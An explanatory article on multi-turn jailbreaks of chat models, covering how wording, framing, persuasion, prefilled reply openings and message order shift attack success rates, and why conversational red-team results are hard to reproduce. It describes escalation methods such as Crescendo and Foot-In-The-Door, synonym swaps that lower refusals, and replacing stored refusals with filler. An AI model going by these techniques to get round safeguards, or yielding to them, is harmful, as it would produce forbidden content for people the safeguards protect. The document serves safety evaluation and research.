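# How wording and message order change multi-turn jailbreak results, and why conversational safety tests are hard to replicate

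## What is a multi-turn safety failure, and how do people test for one?

A multi-turn safety failure occurs when a chat model, over several turns of one conversation, produces something that its safety training should make it refuse. Developers train models like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapon instructions or hate propaganda. A model that usually declines such a request at the start of a chat sometimes complies when the request comes at the end of a longer exchange in which every step looked innocent.

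In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tried ten forbidden tasks by hand on seven chat models of the time. With up to four attempts at each task, they succeeded in 69 of the 70 task-model combinations. Newer models resist better but still often fail. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published attack methods under the same tight limits and counted a success only when three separate judges agreed. The best method succeeded on 67.3% of harmful goals against OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and 25.2% against GPT-5 (2025).

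### What the model reads at each turn

A chat model retains nothing between messages, so anything it knows about the earlier conversation comes from text sent with the new message. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's interface for developers is "stateless", meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation with each request. (A trial feature lets Anthropic's server hold the earlier messages for a few minutes, so that the program sends only the new ones.) The developer can also write some or all of the earlier replies in that conversation instead of using the model's own.

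Software then turns the list of messages into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running models, explains this step. Markers in the sequence show which text came from the user, which from the model and which from the developer, whose standing instructions form the "system prompt". The model's reply is its continuation of the sequence. Models use different markers, even when they share a base model, and the wrong markers make a model perform much worse. A tester who runs a model on their own machine can therefore change the result by using the wrong markers, even if the wording of the conversation stays the same.

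Zhang and colleagues give this a compact notation. Call the user's message at turn $t$ $q_t$ and the model's reply $r_t$; a *turn* is the two together. The *history* before turn $t$ is everything said up to then:

$$H_{t-1} = \{(q_1, r_1), (q_2, r_2), \ldots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\}$$

The model $M$ produces its reply from the new message and this history, and the finished turn joins the record:

$$r_t \sim M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

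The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". This notation follows *SoK*, a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026). Zhang and colleagues use an equals sign, which is less accurate because a model gives probabilities to many possible continuations and the software usually picks among them by chance, so the same message after the same history can get a different answer.

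The notation shows why a change in an early turn can affect every later one. Suppose a tester alters only $q_1$. The first reply now comes from a different distribution. Both the altered message and the model's reply go into $H_1$, which is part of $H_2$, $H_3$ and every later history. Even if the model happens to give exactly the same first reply as before, the altered message remains in the history and can still affect later replies. A tester who reads each reply before writing the next message adds another path, since a different $r_1$ will probably lead them to write a different $q_2$. This doesn't determine the size of the effect, which could range from nil to decisive depending on the conversation.

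The early material also stays within the model's input limit in conversations of the usual length. Models can take in only so much text at once, but the smallest limit among the models attacked in *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) was 8,000 tokens, and the successful attacks averaged between about 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, depending on the model.

The record can also include text from before the user types anything. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues start the history with a prior context, $H_0 = C_0$, which holds the system prompt if there is one. The public generally can't see the system prompt. They use a *deployed system*, which is the model together with its system prompt, filters, routing (the choice of which model answers) and memory. The difference between the model and the deployed system showed up in the hand-run tests of 2024, when Google's Gemini Pro wrote the forbidden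 text on two tasks and an output filter then intervened. Russinovich and colleagues counted both as successes after getting the same behaviour from the model without the filter.

### One harmless conversation

A harmless example makes this field's vocabulary easier to follow. In this example, a developer has trained a model never to reveal the culprit in a detective novel. A user opens a chat and asks outright who the murderer is in a certain book. The model responds with a *refusal*, declining to answer and offering a summary without spoilers.

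The user starts a new chat and asks what the book is about. The model describes a weekend party at a country house where the host dies. The user asks which guests had quarrelled with the host, and the model lists the doctor, the niece and the pianist. Then the user asks which of the three the detective accuses in the last chapter, and the model replies that it is the pianist.

A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Those three messages were a jailbreak. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues call a jailbreak multi-turn only if it includes at least two messages with the model's replies to them, or if the attacker coordinates several conversations towards one goal. A single message with an invented dialogue pasted into it does not count. Unlike a multi-turn jailbreak, a multi-turn failure always happens within one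 conversation, and it does not depend on the user's motive, since a reader curious about the plot could have sent the same three messages.

*Red-teaming* means deliberately searching for such failures before or while attackers do. It needs a *judge*, the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as a safety failure. Zhang and colleagues distinguish judges that see only the latest reply and the forbidden goal from judges that see the whole conversation. A judge that saw only the words "the pianist" could hardly tell that the model had revealed a secret. If the model had answered that it certainly wasn't the doctor, it would have leaked part of the secret, and a judge limited to yes or no would have had to count that as either a full failure or none at all. Rahman and colleagues instead had GPT-4o score each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack. Its verdicts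 matched those of a standard classifier 84.5% of the time.

The tester also needs a *budget*: how many turns a conversation may have, how often the tester may retry a message or restart the chat, and how many strategies they may try. Once the judge and the budget are fixed, the usual summary is the *attack success rate*, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{goals for which the judge records a success within the budget}}{\text{goals attempted}}$$

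If the user tried 20 novels and the judge recorded a leak for nine, the attack success rate (ASR) would be 45%. That rate depends on the counting rules as much as on the model, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate model safety, does not rank published rates.

Researchers often study three kinds of change to a conversation like this one. A change of *wording* keeps the request and its stated purpose but uses different words. For example, the last message might ask whom the detective names in the final chapter. A change of *framing* alters the situation in which the request appears. The user might say they are a teacher preparing a lesson on the book. A change of *order* rearranges the messages, such as by putting the question about the accusation before the one about the quarrels.

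The example also shows how hard it is to change only one of these. If the tester moves the last question earlier, "which of the three" refers to nothing, because the model has not yet listed anybody. The tester then has to rewrite the message, so the two conversations differ in wording as well as order. The *escalation schedule* is the order in which the messages become more sensitive and the size of each step. A tester could go from the plot to the accusation in one jump or in six small steps and arrive at the same last question, but the messages before it would be quite different.

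### The main families of multi-turn test

Published methods number in the dozens, but four ideas account for most of the ones that later studies compare.

In gradual escalation, the user starts with a general, harmless question and goes a little further with each message. Russinovich and colleagues' Crescendo method works this way. It builds on the model's earlier replies, so the user hardly has to mention the forbidden subject.

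In another family, the attacker makes small requests before larger ones, hoping that agreement to the small ones will carry over. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) took the idea for *Foot-In-The-Door* (FITD) from a 1966 psychology experiment, in which people who had first agreed to display a small road-safety sign were much more willing to put up a large one. This method differs little from gradual escalation, and Russinovich and colleagues cite the same psychological effect to explain Crescendo.

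A tester can also plan several approaches to one goal and try them in turn. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, ActorAttack, now called ActorBreaker. It finds different people or things connected to the goal and plans a separate conversation around each.

Finally, automated attacker models are language models that do the tester's whole job. X-Teaming, from Rahman and colleagues, divides the work among a planner, an attacker that writes the messages, a verifier that scores the replies and an optimiser that rewrites messages after a setback.

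These families overlap, since software can run any of them. For anyone repeating a test, a method's family matters less than when its messages are written and how much searching it allows.

| Method | When the messages are written | Budget in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | One at a time, after each reply | By hand, at most four attempts per task |
| FITD | As a ladder beforehand, with extra steps after a refusal | 12 levels of request, three attempts per goal |
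| ActorAttack / ActorBreaker | Beforehand, with optional changes during the chat | Three lines of approach, at most five messages each |
| X-Teaming | One at a time, following a plan | 50 candidate plans per goal, at most seven turns, up to four rewrites per turn |

ActorAttack can plan a whole conversation without contacting the target, because the attacker model also predicts the target's replies. Ren and colleagues reasoned that models with similar training data would answer similarly, so one set of messages might work on many of them. Crescendo has no fixed script to reuse on other models, because its messages depend on the target's actual replies. Russinovich and colleagues say this makes it hard to build a fixed multi-turn test set, and they propose using an automated version of their attack instead.

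### Testing by hand and by machine

In *manual red-teaming*, people probe a model themselves and adapt as they go. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a large exercise at the data company Scale AI that produced the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset. Most of the testers had worked on at least three leading models before those models were released. Each had up to 30 minutes per goal in an ordinary chat window, where they could not edit the model's earlier replies or write the start of its next one. Testers rated their own attempts as failed, partly successful or fully successful. After a partial success, a second tester started over without the first tester's notes. A reviewer checked the full successes, a third tester stepped in if the reviewer rejected one, and GPT-4o made a final check. Testers were not required to use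 more than one turn, but about 92% of the successful conversations on the main set of goals had multiple turns.

A success rate from this procedure depends on the team's habits and experience, and on the 30-minute time limit. Readers can only infer much of what happened from the transcript, such as why a tester switched approaches.

An automated test replaces the human tester with a program, which makes it easier to try the same goal many times. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) ran Crescendo 20 times for each combination of model and goal, using PyRIT, an open-source testing tool. An attacker model wrote the messages, within a limit of ten turns and ten backtracks (steps back after a refusal), and a scorer model judged the results. The scorer did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, even though they had given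 it their criteria, so they carried out five attacks by hand to make sure those attacks met the definition.

Both manual and automated tests can be either fixed or adaptive. A person can read messages off a sheet, and an attacker model can respond to every reply. Zhang and colleagues break adaptation down into decisions that either kind of tester must make after each reply, namely whether to carry on, reword the message, go back to an earlier point or give up. A transcript of the successful conversation may leave out the abandoned branches, even though they used up part of the budget.

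"Running the test again" could mean several things. In *fixed-history replay*, the second tester gives the model the recorded conversation, including its replies, and has it regenerate only the last reply. In *scripted replay*, they resend the recorded user messages, and the model writes a new reply to each. In an *adaptive repeat*, they follow the same procedure from the beginning but adapt their messages to the model's new replies. In the detective novel example, a scripted replay could go wrong at the second turn because the model might list four quarrelsome guests this time, and the recorded question about "the three" would no longer fit the conversation.

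A multi-turn result raises two questions. How much would the outcome have changed if the tester had chosen different wording, framing or message order? And how much of it could a second tester reproduce with the same model and the first tester's records?

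## How much can wording and framing change a refusal?

Rewording a request can turn a near-certain refusal into a near-certain answer, but for many requests it changes almost nothing. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini how to make a regulated drug, using seven versions of the question that were all meant to be unpersuasive. The model complied in 0.7% of conversations with one version and in 99.9% with another. When they tested a larger set of requests on GPT-4o, the model never complied in a fifth of the comparisons, with or without a persuasive framing.

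Wording and framing can change the outcome much more easily for a request that a model refuses about half the time than for one it nearly always refuses. Most of the published results fit that pattern.

### New words, a new purpose or a new form

A user can change a request's wording, its framing (for example, by praising the model), and its form (for example, by adding a line break or putting the whole question into verse).

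It helps to distinguish rewording a request from adding a stated purpose, because a changed answer doesn't always mean a mistake. If two wordings ask for exactly the same thing and the model refuses only one, at least one response is wrong by the developer's own standard. A stated purpose, however, adds information. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same query can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it and why, and that safety systems currently can't check either. A nurse and a poisoner might send the same question about a lethal dose. A model that answers after reading "I am a nurse" has responded to relevant but unverified information.

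In practice, the three kinds overlap. For example, someone who rewrites a request in a frightened tone will usually explain the fear, which also gives the model a reason for the request.

### Why one word can tip the balance

A model turns each token in a prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each layer. A *direction* is a fixed pattern of change in that list, such as raising some numbers and lowering others. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. Moving the activations along this *refusal direction* makes the model more likely to refuse, and moving them the opposite way makes it more likely to comply. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reviews later work that found several such directions, or directions that work only under certain conditions, so the idea of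 a single refusal direction is a simplification.

Both the meaning of a request and its individual words, even irrelevant ones, move the activations along this direction. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita took 130 prompts that all eight of their models had answered and added a harm-related word that had nothing to do with the request. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

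An invented example shows why the same push can have a large or a small effect. Suppose that everything in the prompt adds up to a compliance score $s$, and that the chance of compliance follows the logistic curve:

$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

At $s = 0$ the model complies half the time. Now suppose a change of wording always adds 1 to the score.

| Starting point | Score | Chance of compliance |
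|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | −0.5 to 0.5 | 38% to 62% |
| Nearly always refused | −5 to −4 | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Nearly always answered | 4 to 5 | 98.2% to 99.3% |

The change multiplies the odds of compliance by about 2.7 in every row, but it raises the compliance rate by 24 points near the boundary and by only about one point at either end. Real models needn't follow this curve exactly, and a given word won't shift every prompt by the same amount. Still, if a tester reports only that "rewording added 24 points", that figure reflects the starting compliance rate as much as the rewording.

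### What happens when researchers replace a single word

*Which Words a Model Fears* (November 2026) has the most detailed measurements of individual words. It covers eight open models from four families, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

To find a direction for each model, the researchers combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each pairing a harm-related word with a neutral one of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added each word to the end of each prompt and recorded the activations just before the model began its reply. They then subtracted the neutral version's activations from the harmful version's, which removed whatever the two had in common, and averaged the differences to get the direction. To check that the direction affects behaviour, they added it to the activations. This raised refusals by 4 to 39 points,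 while random directions of the same size changed them by at most 2.

Next they attached 71,583 words, one at a time, to 48 harmless prompts that their main test model, Qwen3.5-4B, tended to refuse, and measured how far each word moved the activations along this direction. In the resulting ranking, slurs, sexual terms and words for violent crime were at the refusal end, and words for literary styles were at the other. They made a separate ranking for each of the other seven models, using eight prompts per model. The rankings agree only moderately, so wording that changes whether one model refuses may have little effect on another.

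The researchers used the tables to test rewording. In each prompt, they swapped the word most associated with refusal for a synonym without harmful associations. As a control, they replaced a word that scored near zero in the table. On harmless prompts that the models often refused, swapping the sensitive word cut refusals by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the control.

On harmful prompts, the swap cut the refusal rate by 0.08 to 0.23 but raised the harmfulness of the replies, as scored by an automatic judge, by at most 0.04, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The refusal label depended only on whether a reply contained a sentence declining the request, so a model could drop that sentence and still give an answer that helps nobody do harm. A test that counts refusals would therefore find a larger effect of wording here than a test that counts harmful answers. The swap was possible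 for only 64% of these prompts, partly because some words, such as "bomb", have no harmless-sounding synonym.

Most of the effect came from simply replacing the sensitive word. A randomly chosen synonym cut refusals by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the best one from the table cut them by only another 2 to 8.

The researchers picked 24 words by intuition that they expected to reassure Qwen3.5-4B, for instance by suggesting an educational or professional purpose. None of the six groups of words clearly lowered refusals on harmful prompts, and words suggesting containment raised them by 7.5 points. This is some reason to doubt a human tester's explanation of why a particular phrase worked, although adding single words to a prompt is very different from writing a good cover story. All the prompts were in English, and language models rather than people judged whether the synonyms preserved the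 meaning.

### Paraphrases, tones and verse

Paraphrasing whole sentences tests wording more realistically, but makes it harder to keep the request the same. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts that look risky. They sent the resulting 10,000 or so prompts to nine models with random sampling switched off. Two Llama 2 models from 2023 refused about 60% of the prompts. The other seven, which included OpenAI's reasoning model o3, refused between 2% and 8%. Because these seven models answered the great majority of prompts, rewording usually made no difference to whether they refused.

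They also tried to measure how inconsistent the refusals were by comparing each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals counted as severely inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. That gap is hard to interpret because the score isn't a count of contradictions. It combines three signals from inside the model and rises when the model represents the refused and answered prompts as less alike. The filter for paraphrases was also loose enough that some paraphrases probably changed the request.

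Changes in tone have produced larger reported effects. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in eleven tones, such as polite, fearful and angry, and tried them on 16 models. On requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, rewriting by GPT-4.1 raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 7.0% to 64.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 14.0% to 28.5% for xAI's much larger Grok 4. On a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had posted online, Grok 4's ASR rose only from 9.0% to 9.6%.

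These figures appear to count a request as a success if *any* of the eleven tones worked. Averaged over the 16 models, the original HarmBench wording succeeded about 10% of the time. The best single tone reached only 13.8%, and eight of the eleven did worse than the original wording. So a good part of tone's apparent effect probably comes from having eleven tries instead of one.

Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the requests in neutral language, which lowered Grok 4's rate on HarmBench to 5.5%. They take such drops as evidence that tone itself causes the failures. But 5.5% is well below the 14.0% for the original requests, which had no added emotional tone, so the rewriting must have changed something besides tone, perhaps by softening the request.

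Putting a request in verse may have a stronger effect. Bisconti and colleagues (2025) tested this on 25 frontier models, and Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita report that harmful requests in verse succeeded at up to 18 times the rate for prose. That ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate. In the logistic example, a shift of about 3 would multiply a 0.7% chance by 18, raising it to about 12%. Turning a request into a poem also gives the model a literary task, so it changes more than the wording.

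Wording can affect the judge as well. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on differently worded refusals, including one in pirate dialect. Every version had an average safety score between 0.96 and 1, as a refusal should. But each paraphrase had at least one prompt on which its score differed from the standard refusal's by more than 0.94. A tester who sees a single surprising flip should therefore read the reply before blaming the model being tested.

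### Punctuation at the start of a reply

An October 2026 experiment found a very large effect of punctuation, but in an unusual setting. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) used Olmo-3-7B, a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to behave as a chat assistant. They gave it 200 unsafe prompts and wrote the beginning of each reply. In two of their conditions the reply began with "Okay", and only the punctuation and whitespace around the word differed. With one version 0.2% of replies were harmful, and with the other 42.4% were.

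They attribute the difference to the kinds of training text in which the model had seen each opening. "Okay" opened 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in one stage of its training. After the safer version, the model tended to discuss the request before answering it. In one example with the other version, it started giving instructions immediately.

They tested this on mathematics by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout that stage of the training data and training the model again. Starting a reply with "Chicken" then raised accuracy on a set of maths problems to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. This is good evidence that an opening can get its effect from training data rather than from its meaning. The safety result is less fully explained, because they didn't run the same kind of test for refusals and both versions of "Okay" moved the model's activations towards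 the reasoning examples.

The 42.4% figure doesn't measure what a user could achieve by changing their punctuation. In an ordinary chat the user writes the message and the model writes the whole reply, including its first word. Wang and colleagues separate the two steps. For a prompt $x$, an opening $c$ and the rest of the reply $y$:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

The experiment fixed the opening $c$ and measured the second factor, what followed it. A user's wording also affects the first factor, the chance that the model begins with $c$, and safety training can make a dangerous opening very unlikely. The result matters more to testers who run models on their own machines or use software that lets them write the start of a reply. If two of these testers format that opening differently, they may get very different results from the same prompts.

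### Persuasion and other social framings

The persuasion experiments at the Wharton School are useful because they have matched controls. The researchers, who included the psychologist Robert Cialdini, tested his seven principles of persuasion: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity). For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control of similar length, tone and context that didn't.

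In one test from the 2025 study, the user asked GPT-4o mini to call them a jerk, which it often declined to do. In the authority version, the user said a world-famous AI developer had promised that the model would help, while in the control the promise came from a man who knew nothing about AI. The model complied 72% of the time in the authority version and 32% of the time in the control.

The other request was for instructions to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. The study ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of two requests, seven principles and two versions, for a total of 28,000. Average compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%. When the team added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect shrank from 39 percentage points to 28.

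The controls are at least as informative as the treatments. They contained no deliberate persuasion, but incidental differences in their lead-ins raised compliance with the lidocaine question from 0.7% for the bare question to 99.9% for a version that began with a few friendly sentences. Adding praise for the model to the friendly version could hardly raise compliance further, and the rate was 99.6%. Anyone who tested only the friendly version with and without praise would have concluded that framing doesn't matter for this request, while anyone who tested only the bare question would have concluded that the model almost never helps.

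A larger study from May 2026, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, so that the models worked through the request before replying. The team ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, principle, version and six regulated substances, making 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

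Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, notes that those percentages include partial compliance, where the model named some ingredients but left out details such as quantities. A language model did the grading, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, who checked 70 conversations.

The 16-point average doesn't carry over to requests the models nearly always refuse, because the team ran a pilot on every candidate substance and chose those that the models neither always refused nor always explained. This was a sensible way to detect an effect, since refusal rates are most sensitive to wording in that middle range.

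The commitment treatment also changed more than the framing. It put an easier request and the model's answer to it before the real question, which changed the conversation history. It had the largest effect, an increase from 47% to 83%. The average increase for the other six principles was about 12 points.

The differences in compliance between the control prompts were again larger than the average effect of persuasion. Averaged over all models and substances, compliance was 19% with the control wording for one principle and 57% with the control wording for another. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles, because the results depend so much on how they wrote each prompt.

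Framing can also backfire. Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance "plummets" when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, so they had to make some of the appeals less obvious. The results therefore apply to appeals already adapted to these models, and clumsier ones might have had no effect or reduced compliance. The researchers also found that models were more likely to comply when told about a survey of people who favoured compliance, but a survey of AIs had no effect.

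Older experiments show the same pattern, with larger numbers. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) reports success rates above 92% for persuasive rewrites on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it allowed ten trials. In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, polite requests for disinformation succeeded 78% of the time on OpenAI's davinci-002, compared with 67% for neutral ones. On davinci-003, which already complied with 86% of neutral requests, politeness added only 4 percentage points.

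### When wording matters much, and when little

The clearest evidence for floors and ceilings comes from the GPT-4o pilot in the 2025 persuasion study, which paired each of seven requests with each of seven persuasion principles, for 49 comparisons. In 12 of them, the model always complied with the control prompt, so persuasion could not raise compliance. In another 10, it never complied with either version. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%, a much smaller effect than on GPT-4o mini.

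Some newer models comply with whole classes of request almost always or almost never. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked models to argue for extreme positions without any jailbreak. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. Rewording can't make much difference when a model already complies. When a model refuses a plain request, testers have to vary the wording to find out how close it was to complying. In a 2026 audit of online harms, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found that Claude was good at refusing harmful requests even when the attacker approached them indirectly, both in the consumer product and through the developer interface.

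Wording therefore matters most for requests that a model refuses only some of the time, such as questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, and for harmless questions that contain alarming words. It matters least when the model refuses or complies almost every time. The size of the effect on the biggest models of late 2026 is less certain, because the word-level experiments used small open models and the 2026 persuasion study used each company's smaller models.

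A small effect on one attempt can still matter to somebody who keeps trying. In the logistic example, increasing the success rate per attempt from 0.7% to 1.8% would raise the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts from 49% to 84%.

Most of these experiments also put the whole request into a single message. In a longer conversation, earlier turns may bring the model closer to complying with a request it would normally refuse. Wording that would have made no difference at the start could then determine whether it complies.

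## Does the order of the messages matter?

Message order matters a great deal on some models and hardly at all on others. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues led up to forbidden requests with questions that grew steadily more sensitive, then tried the same questions in a jumbled order. Jumbling them cut the success rate from 96% to 24% on the chat model Vicuna-7b, but on Mistral it was 100% either way. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the experiment used only 50 requests and some of its figures contradict each other. Rearranging a conversation can also make it harder to follow, and a model may be responding to that rather than to the order itself.

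### Three schedules of the same length

The experiment used MRCJ, an existing attack method that puts a series of auxiliary questions before the forbidden request. The questions come from a collection that labels each one with a level of harmfulness. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and compared three escalation schedules. In the rising schedule, every question was more sensitive than the last. The second repeated mild questions throughout, and the third covered the same range of levels as the rising schedule, but in random order. The 50 forbidden requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success.

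| Model | Rising | Repeated mild questions | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues write that the rising schedule was the strongest on all seven models. In their table, no other schedule beats it, but it ties with repeated mild questions on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. Mistral had little room to show a difference because its starting rate was already 68%, calculated by subtracting its reported gain from its final rate. They also write that the rising schedule's lead was largest on models with robust safety training, such as ChatGLM and Llama-3, but on ChatGLM it led by only 8 and 14 percentage points.

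The two Vicuna models had by far the largest drop under random order. Yet repeating mild questions worked just as well on them as escalating, so escalation can't explain why the rising schedule succeeded. Something about the random order must have made the attack less effective. A sensitive question near the start may have drawn a refusal, which then stayed in the conversation history.

The 72-point gap on Vicuna-7b also depends heavily on what counts as a success. Under random order, only 12 of the 50 requests succeeded, but the replies had a mean score of 3.26, which is possible only if at least 27 of the other 38 scored exactly 3. Counting a 3 as a success would have raised the rate from 24% to at least 78%. For Vicuna-13b, the same change would have raised it from 28% to at least 92%. Order did change the replies, since Vicuna-7b's mean score was 4.84 under the rising schedule, but the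 measured effect would have been much smaller with a more lenient threshold.

### The same endpoint, reached in different steps

In a second experiment on the same models, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues kept the rising pattern but varied its pace. They tried seven profiles, each rising the same total number of levels in four steps of zero, one or two levels. The table gives the lowest and highest final success rates among the profiles.

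| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 10% | 100% |
| Llama-3 | 20% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 80% |
| ChatGLM | 62% | 100% |
| Mistral | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13b | 82% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7b | 86% | 100% |

A tester who tried a single profile could therefore have reported 20% or 96% for the same Llama-3 model. Averaging over the seven models hides most of this variation. The averages range only from 71% to 90%, because a profile that did badly on one model often did well on another.

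Extra attempts don't explain why success rates differed between profiles on Llama-3. Each profile used between 130 and 625 exchanges with the model in total, and the profile with the lowest success rate used the most.

More escalation didn't always raise the success rate. With one profile, the rate on Qwen2 was 90% after the second step and 10% after the fourth. According to the appendix, a request counts as a success once any reply reaches the threshold within the turn budget. A running total under that rule can't fall, so the step-by-step figures must follow a different one.

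The two Vicuna models, which had the largest drop under random order, varied least between these profiles. None of the profiles returned to a milder level. For these models, the pace of escalation seems to matter little as long as the messages don't become milder again.

### How much of this could be chance?

For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ requests, the standard error, a measure of the typical random error, is:

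$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 requests and a rate of 74%, the standard error is 6.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A difference smaller than about two of these combined standard errors could easily be chance. By that standard, the rising schedule clearly beat random order on only three of the seven models, Llama-3 and the two Vicunas. It beat repeated mild questions clearly on Llama-3 and less certainly on Gemma-2-9B.

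The two experiments offer a way to check this, because one of the seven profiles rose by one level at every step, much like the rising schedule in the first experiment. Gemma-2-9B scored 72% both times. Llama-3 scored 82% in the first experiment and 68% in the second, which chance could explain. ChatGLM, however, scored 74% and 96%. The combined standard error is:

$$\sqrt{6.2^2 + 2.8^2} \approx 6.8 \text{ points}$$

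The 22-point gap is 3.2 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 500 comparisons. This calculation treats the two sets of requests as independent, but both experiments used the same 50 requests, so chance is probably an even less likely explanation.

The appendix to *SoK* doesn't explain the gap. Both experiments used the same models, requests and scoring. The two schedules may have differed in length, since the appendix specifies four steps for the second experiment but gives no number for the first. An error in one of the tables seems at least as likely. ChatGLM's final mean score is 3.94 in both experiments, which would be quite a coincidence if these were separate runs. Its results in the second experiment also include a 98% success rate and a mean score of 3.22, but if 49 of 50 replies had scored at least 4, the mean would have been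 at least 3.94.

The second experiment also repeated a test by accident, because all seven profiles began with the same one-level step. Their success rates after that step should have been about equal, but they ranged from 38% to 80% on Mistral and from 10% to 42% on ChatGLM. On Llama-3, two profiles with the same first two steps had rates of 10% and 42% after the second step. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be sampling error.

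MRCJ sampled its auxiliary questions at random, so different profiles may have received different questions. Some of the spread from 20% to 96% on Llama-3 would then come from the questions rather than the size of the steps. Rising order also beat random order by 34 points on Llama-3, but that gap is only about as large as this unexplained variation. The Vicuna result is more reliable, because the rates after the first step differed by at most 2 points on Vicuna-7b and 10 on Vicuna-13b.

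### When a sensitive message comes too early

A message that a model refuses near the start of a conversation may succeed later, after enough harmless context. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Not All Turns Matter* while training an attacker model. They studied five-turn conversations with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and had another model label each of the attacker's messages as safe, controversial or unsafe. Successful attacks typically began with safe messages and became more harmful. Failed attacks often turned unsafe too soon or stayed mild too long.

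The effect of an early refusal depended on the target model. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

He and colleagues compared different conversations rather than moving a single message to another position, so the successful conversations may have differed in other ways too. Their stopping rule may also exaggerate the pattern. An attack ended as soon as a reply passed the harmfulness threshold, so if an unsafe message worked on the second turn, the conversation never reached five turns. Comparing only five-turn conversations leaves out those cases, which makes early caution look more necessary than it may be.

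Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. Using a role-playing attack called STAR, they kept the final request the same and inserted a refusal at different points in the earlier conversation. The refusal lowered compliance wherever they put it, most strongly when it came late or replaced the opening scene.

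This fits the idea that refusals in the history hurt the random schedule on the Vicuna models, although nobody has checked those conversations for refusals. It also shows how much the results depend on the tester's access. STAR normally replaces refusals in the stored history with harmless filler. A tester can do that through a developer interface but not in an ordinary chat window, where the refusal stays in the conversation unless the tester can edit their own message.

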